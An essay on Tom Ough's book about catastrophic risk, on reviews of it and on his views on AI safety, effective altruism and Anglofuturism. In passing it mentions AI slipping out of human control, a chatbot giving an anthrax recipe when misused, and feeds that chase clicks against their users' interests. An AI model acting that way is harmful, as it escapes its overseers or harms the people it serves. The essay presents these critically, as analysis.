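The publisher of Ough's book advertises it with "Consummate and thorough" from The Times and "Darkly entertaining" from The Spectator. Steven Poole, who reviewed it for The Spectator in August 2025, called it an "entertainingly dark book", so the publisher seems to have rearranged his words. The advertisement also omits that Poole enjoyed Ough's "vim and colour", found some of the jokes misjudged, and thought there were too many chapters about AI.

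One reviewer's favourite chapter was the one about drilling very deep holes. Another, whom Ough quoted with amusement, wrote that geothermal energy was outside his "natural curiosities".

Ordinary readers were split on the AI material too. On Goodreads, 15 of the 24 people who rated Ough's book gave it four or five stars. Ricardo Motti was exhausted after eight chapters and described the effect as "blah blah apocalypse blah blah AI". Matthew Tortora thought the book became livelier in the middle, with FHI and the people around it. Gavin, who disclosed that he is a friend of Ough's, praised its "lightness". He argued that most writing about existential risk has become political, gossipy or haunted, and that Ough avoids this because he is a "cheerful embedded observer". Ough's closeness to his subjects might also explain why another reader, joan, found the book full of "egotistical brainiacs".

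The most detailed complaint on the site comes from an unnamed reader who disliked Ough's faith in technology and his concentration on rich countries. The reader also wondered how seriously to take the big thinkers at FHI when they couldn't hire a competent office manager, but a badly run office is weak evidence that their ideas were wrong. The same reader says the book ignores better regulation, but admits to skimming from the FHI chapter onwards, and the chapter on AI governance, Chapter 12, comes after that. W. S. Luk's objection is harder to answer. Luk says Ough writes mostly about government experts and company founders, and is more confident than Luk is that existing institutions can cope.

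### Poole's case against the AI chapters

In his review, Poole objects to the premise of these chapters as well as their number. He thinks AI "doomerism" is probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult", and that asteroids, solar storms, volcanoes and germ warfare are much more dangerous in the real world.

His weakest point is his supposition that Anthropic found the word "safety" in AISI's original name distasteful. He notes that the government changed the name when it announced that Anthropic would help to improve public services. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from 14 February 2025, confirms the timing. But it attributes the Anthropic agreement to a separate body, the Sovereign AI unit, and says ministers wanted similar deals with other companies. The official reason for the new name was a focus on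 threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, with a new team to study criminal uses of AI.

The official reason for the change may not be the real one, but it would be odd for Anthropic to have pushed for it, because the company has built its reputation on safety and its chief executive had publicly put the odds of catastrophe as high as one in four. Politics is a better explanation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change days after an AI summit in Paris where, as Sifted reported, Emmanuel Macron and senior EU officials had promoted European AI companies and warned against regulating them too heavily. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the same summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. A government that wanted growth and good relations with Washington had its own reasons to drop the word "safety".

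Poole could have said more about what AISI gave up. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", but according to the press release it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Fortune (2025) that the government had previously promised to tackle such harms through AISI and that it was unclear who would do so now.

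This gives some support to his charge that nobody in the book seems bothered by the harm AI already does. He has in mind students who stop thinking, lawyers who cite invented cases, and artists and writers whose work AI companies have taken without permission. But the charge is too sweeping. AISI works on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and has published research on how chatbots can change people's political opinions. Ough himself worries about recommender algorithms. A book about catastrophes also doesn't need to cover the decline of students' schoolwork. Ough did include ageing and geothermal drilling, though, which aren't catastrophic risks either, so it is fair to object that he could have spent a few pages on the people whose livelihoods AI threatens.

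The line between present harms and future catastrophe has also become less clear since Poole wrote. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is an ordinary present harm, but AISI's researchers study the same abilities because a stronger version could do far more damage.

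Poole makes a stronger point about probability estimates. People in AI safety often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI killing everyone, or sometimes to a more loosely defined disaster. Poole compares the exercise to "blindfold darts", since nobody agrees on how to work out the odds of something that has never happened. For example, there are no past cases against which to check Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent, which Ough quoted in the Hobbhahn profile.

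But Poole needs such numbers himself, because he ends by saying that readers may come away with a very low p(doom) for AI and a much higher one for other threats. (In The Spectator Australia's version, he complains about "probability arithmetic" again just before this.) The best-known attempt at such a comparison is in *The Precipice* (2020), where Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and one in a million from asteroids and comets.

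These estimates differ greatly in quality, since astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, while Ord's figure for AI is a considered opinion. But even if he overestimated the danger from AI a thousandfold, the corrected figure would still equal his estimate for supervolcanoes and be a hundred times his estimate for asteroids. To rank AI below asteroids, Poole would need a reason to think the risk from AI is tiny, and the objection that everyone is guessing doesn't provide one.

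Germ warfare is a better candidate, and Poole may be right that it is a greater danger than AI. But he can't treat the two dangers as separate. He agrees with Ough that new DNA technology has made biological weapons more dangerous, and AISI's anthrax test suggests that chatbots may add to that danger.

Poole also doubted that anyone knew how to build a superintelligence, and he described existing systems as "plagiarism machines" that recombine copied work. That is a fair complaint about where the training material came from, but it has become a poor description of what the systems can do. By October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in the government's computer systems. AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could speed up a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

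The cult comparison has some truth in it. Some people in the field do plan their lives around an early end, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, advised the young not to "expect a long life". The field is also small enough for its members to reinforce each other's beliefs. AISI's warnings are not fully independent of the circle Ough describes either, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once worked on AI governance at FHI. But a belief that spreads like a religion can still be correct, and only the evidence can show whether it is.

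AISI's letter to Burnham contains some of that evidence. According to The Straits Times, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI found gaps in every leading model it tested, which supports the first claim. But the examples in The Star are of people misusing a chatbot, such as by getting an anthrax recipe from it, which is different from an AI trying to take over the world.

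The directors admit how uncertain they are, so Poole could reply that they are guessing too. But their argument is harder to dismiss than a p(doom) because it doesn't need a number. If AI's abilities grow faster than the methods for controlling it, the danger grows, whatever its size today. Self reported that they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun, so a government that waited for proof could act too late. Four chapters out of fourteen seems a reasonable share for these risks.

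## What Ough thinks of effective altruism and of the aims of AI safety

Ough gave his opinion of AI safety most directly on 6 August 2025, in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader had asked what the AI safety community was wrong about, which of its ideas seemed far-fetched and what it should focus on more. Ough replied that AI might turn out safe "in an X-risk sort of way" (X-risk is short for existential risk) and still create "a world we wouldn't want to bring into existence".

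His example was recommender algorithms, which choose what comes next in a social media feed. He thought they were "already extractive" and that more powerful AI could make them worse. He wanted more attention to AI that is "conducive to fulfilment" as well as "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula developers often use for how a chatbot should behave. He added that he had "no idea" what such an AI would look like.

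People who worry about AI often divide the danger into misuse, such as a terrorist getting an anthrax recipe from a chatbot, and loss of control, as with the paperclip maximiser. Ough does too, according to *Super-volcanos, Asteroids and Nuclear War* (2025), Live Forever Club's summary of his interview on the podcast Levity. But his worry on the forum needs its own category, because a feed that keeps someone scrolling until two in the morning is doing what its owners want, and the owners aren't trying to hurt anyone.

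The field's definitions of existential risk cover an extreme version of what Ough complains about, because they include the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. If everyone lived comfortably, stared at feeds and could never do anything better, that would be an existential catastrophe. Ough's complaint is partly about how little effort goes into preventing that. He also objects to disappointing worlds that people could still repair, which aren't existential catastrophes.

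### A feed that gives people what they click on

In his short answer, Ough doesn't distinguish between an AI system that avoids killing people, one that obeys its user, and one that is good for its user. A thought experiment by Joe Edelman helps to separate them. Edelman co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that Ough commended in the same answer. Edelman asks readers to imagine being Instagram's recommender system. The app sends the system a user's ID and a history of what that user has clicked on or paused to watch, and the system returns a list of posts. The history doesn't show whether the user was glad to have watched.

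Suppose a woman opens the app at ten in the evening to see what her friends are doing. The system estimates a 30 per cent chance that she will click on a video of strangers fighting in a car park and a 10 per cent chance that she will click on an old friend's invitation to go walking, so it puts the fight first. She watches it, so the system raises its estimate for similar videos, and by midnight she has seen a dozen fights and missed the invitation.

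This feed kills nobody, though a vastly more capable system with the same goal might, for the same reasons as the paperclip maximiser. It does what the company told it to do, which is get clicks, but the woman never gave it an instruction. If she could tell it to put her friends first and stop at half past ten, and it complied, much of what Ough calls extractive would disappear without anyone needing a theory of fulfilment. The obstacle would be commercial, because the company would earn less from her.

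When she changes her mind, doing what she asks may not be good for her. At half past ten she may tell the feed to carry on. A feed that followed her instructions would show her another fight, but one designed only for her good might not. She might also decide, on a calm Sunday morning, that she likes car-park fights and wants more of them. It is much harder to say what a feed designed for her good should do then.

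Ough was also talking about a world, and a feed that suits each of its users could still be bad for their society. In *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers*, a researcher at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points out that an algorithm built around individual values has no way to reason about societies. The proposed remedy is to include social values, such as the health of democracy, in the algorithm's aims, but someone would still have to choose those values.

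### What the Meaning Alignment Institute proposes

Edelman has worked on this problem for a long time. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Couchsurfing, Facebook and Apple have used "meaning-based metrics" that he devised. His institute wants AI systems to distinguish what people value from what they happen to choose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides the task into finding out people's values, reconciling them into a target, and training a model to meet it, and addresses the first two parts.

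In their method, a chatbot first interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer. Someone who starts with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may end up caring that the girl can talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then compare pairs of these values and judge whether moving from one to the other would make a person wiser in that situation. The researchers combine the judgements into a network, called a moral graph, and look for the values that participants most consistently regard as wiser.

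The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that OpenAI paid for the first trial, with 500 people sampled to represent the American population. According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a summary by the same researchers, 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. That figure is impressive for a process that dealt with abortion, but it measures approval of the procedure. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the graph would leave anyone more fulfilled.

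On 31 July 2025, six days before Ough's answers, the Meaning Alignment Institute announced a broader programme, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) set out at length that December. The paper argues that it isn't enough for an AI system to do what its operator wants if the operator wants the wrong thing. A user's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" to the company that runs the feed and then "quarterly revenue" to investors, and some of what the user cared about is lost at each step.

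One of their remedies is an AI "market intermediary" that would bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they had improved those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A company paid this way would have little reason to show the woman fights until midnight. The improvement would be hard to measure, and Edelman and colleagues admit that their whole approach is "still mostly theoretical".

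Much of their paper came out of a workshop at Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab, which Ough assumes replaced FHI. In chapter 8 he quotes the lab's promise of AI that "enhances human flourishing" and teases it for showing classical philosophy more "obeisance" than FHI did, though on the forum he asked for much the same kind of AI.

### Who decides what is good for you?

Ough said he didn't want to "invoke paternalism and nannying". But anyone who designs a feed to be good for people has to decide, or find some way of deciding, what is good for them.

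Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict only the form of a value, just as grammar restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. The abortion interviews give some reason to doubt this. The institute treats "as it says in the Bible" as a slogan with a deeper value behind it. A devout participant might think that obeying scripture was the value, and that the chatbot had talked them into something blander. To their credit, the researchers list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

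But the existing feed isn't neutral either, since it has to put something first. A company could also ask the woman on Sunday what limits she would like on Monday and let her change them whenever she wanted, which would hardly be paternalistic. The paternalism objection is much stronger against a system that infers what she would want on reflection and then overrides her choices. Ough's wish is therefore easier to defend as a demand for more control by users than as a demand for AI that infers what would fulfil them.

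### Numerate, prolix and short of attractive futures

Ough thinks most British journalists still don't know what effective altruism is. Of those who do, he says, some will think at once of Bankman-Fried and others regard longtermists as "sci-fi fantasists doing the bidding of Big Tech", though he knows a few who are well disposed. Chapter 8 quotes a hostile Guardian headline on FHI's closure, "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough complains that the newspaper made too much of a single donation. That is fair, but the donation did matter, since by his own account it was the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

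Ough is friendly towards effective altruism. He likes its quantitative approach to problems, which he says it shares with the progress movement, a network of writers and think tanks that wants cheaper energy, more housing and faster invention. He can imagine the two movements as a "double act" that tries to get the benefits of AI without the disasters. But he finds effective altruist writing "prolix and abstract", even for readers who are effective altruists, and recommends telling a story as one would in a pub.

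His bigger complaint is that the movement is "not very good at envisaging futures people actually want to live in". Chapter 8 includes a partial counterexample, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which considers a world where the development of superintelligent AI has gone well. Bostrom told Ough that the risks had needed attention first, and that it now seemed time to "fill in that other part of the map a bit more". But *Deep Utopia* came out ten years after *Superintelligence*, which somewhat supports Ough's complaint.

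Ough's own hopes for the future seem to include longer lives. The notes to his interview on Levity, a podcast about the science of ageing, say it will discuss what it would mean to treat ageing as seriously as existential threats. Live Forever Club's summary describes ageing as the most certain threat to individuals. But it is unclear how far living longer makes a life more fulfilling. Edelman and colleagues' example of a good AI assistant is one that finds out that a user interested in health wants "vitality and joy" more than extra years. According to the notes to his Visionary interview, Wondercast Studio's *A few ideas on avoiding extinction*, Ough calls human ingenuity our most powerful tool. Most effective altruists would probably share this cheerful view.

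Ough is less positive about the movement's ethics. When he discusses why Oxford's philosophers might have disliked it, he adds in brackets that its "uncompromising utilitarianism" has been known to annoy people. Utilitarians think that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. The description is too sweeping, because a person can accept Singer's argument about the drowning child, and give money away as Ord does, without being a utilitarian. They need only think that a life is worth more than a coat. But many effective altruists do try to count everyone equally, and Ough prefers a vision that allows for special ties.

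### Anglofuturism and the claims of kin

That vision is Anglofuturism, a loose school of thought that imagines a technologically ambitious Britain rooted in its heritage. Ough co-hosts a podcast of the same name. In UnHerd's *Is Sinofuturism coming for the West?* (2025), he calls Anglofuturism a "neo-Gaullist" project, after Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to be modern and independent. The project would use frontier technology to reach a future that "feels like home".

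Ough said on the forum that the "more tasteful versions" of Anglofuturism draw on older and more durable styles than effective altruism does, and better suit people's natural inclination towards kinship. An atheist asked whether he could be a genuine Anglofuturist. Ough, who isn't religious either, saw no reason why not, and said nobody had to be religious to enjoy the idea of a "Bishopric of Mars".

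He granted that a truly impartial person would probably be unimpressed by a worldview based on kinship and might find it too whimsical for "a world that's on fire". Without taking a side, he said that who was right depended on one's "moral calibration".

If Anglofuturism is mainly about what the future should look like, it is mostly compatible with impartial morality. People who feel at home are probably happier, so an impartial moralist can approve of bishops on Mars and want Nigerians and Koreans to have futures where they feel just as at home. The two views conflict when there is only enough money for either a British railway or treating a neglected disease abroad, and Ough doesn't say which he would choose.

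### Is the West on the right track?

When someone on the forum asked what a second book about catastrophic risks would cover, Ough said it had become "less obvious" to him that the West was on the right track. He thought this was his most likely next subject, though he wasn't sure it counted as a global catastrophic risk in "the classic taxonomy". Three essays he wrote for UnHerd in 2025 show this change in his thinking.

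The first, from May, is the one about Sinofuturism, the artist Lawrence Lek's name for China's vision of the future. Ough thinks China is already doing what Anglofuturists only talk about, but he finds the human toll appalling. He wants neither the extreme of China, which displaced at least 1.4 million people to build the Three Gorges Dam, nor that of Britain, which spent £100 million on a shed to protect rare bats from a railway.

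He also reported a common view among AI researchers that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world indefinitely. William Matthews of Chatham House, a foreign affairs think tank, told Ough that he expected slower progress and a lasting split between American and Chinese systems. Ough still wrote that the prospect of a world shaped by the Chinese Communist Party's values "ought to focus the mind".

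A permanent world tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so this fear fits the classic taxonomy better than Ough suggests. But his answer could make AI more dangerous. If the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, every country has a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to make the systems safe. Ough calls for a Western revival and regrets that Britain ignored a warning that it had a brief chance to lead in language models, but he doesn't discuss this problem.

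*Will Nvidia eat the world?* (July 2025) describes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, talking over President Macron on a stage in Paris. Ough fears that countries that depend on other people's AI will end up governed by "algorithmic values" that are "not quite" their own, which is the problem of the feed on a national scale. He admits that full independence is close to a "mirage", because nearly every country has to buy its best chips from abroad, but he thinks partial dependence is much better than total dependence.

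Ough ends the Nvidia essay by saying that the concentration of intelligence and power is dangerous "if the doomers are correct". His essay is about who controls AI, but the people he calls doomers mostly fear AI that nobody controls, and a French system could go wrong in that way just as badly as an American one.

By October he was writing about American politics. *MAGA's Dark Abundance mission* (Ough, 2025) compares two groups that want America to build more. The liberal group wants growth for everybody. The other, which the political scientist Steven Teles calls "Dark Abundance", is harsher and more nationalist. Ough calls it chauvinist, meaning that it is for a particular group of people. He thinks chauvinism can get results, citing an executive order that loosened the rules on supersonic flight and was presented as a patriotic effort. But he warns against getting used to cutting corners,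 and says a still more ruthless movement might excuse things such as eugenics and wars of conquest in the name of progress.

Two months earlier Ough had recommended kinship as a source of attractive futures, and here he described what loyalty to one's own group can be used to justify. He plainly sees both sides, but offers no rule for having kinship without what it can be used to justify. In late 2026 he wrote again about Britain's slowness over AI.

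### Criticism from a friend

Ough called the people at the Meaning Alignment Institute "my friends", and he has done paid work for organisations in and around effective altruism. These ties have probably influenced him. When the forum reader invited him to name the AI safety community's mistakes and far-fetched ideas, he named none and answered only the gentler question about what deserved more attention. He mostly criticises effective altruism for its prose and its imagination. He may have been more polite because he was a guest on the movement's own website.

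Ough is close to the movement, but he still presents its critics' views in chapter 8. His doubt about whether people would want to live in a safe AI future is also serious, and it partly answers Poole's charge that nobody in the book cares about present harms. An Anglofuturist may have come to this doubt more easily than someone who had spent years calculating the odds of extinction.

He says less about power within the field. On the forum he didn't ask whether a small group of donors and researchers should have so much influence over how the world prepares for AI, which may affect everyone. He did raise the equivalent problem with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He said such projects would affect everyone, which "seems to demand accountability", though he doubted that everyone on the planet would ever get a vote.
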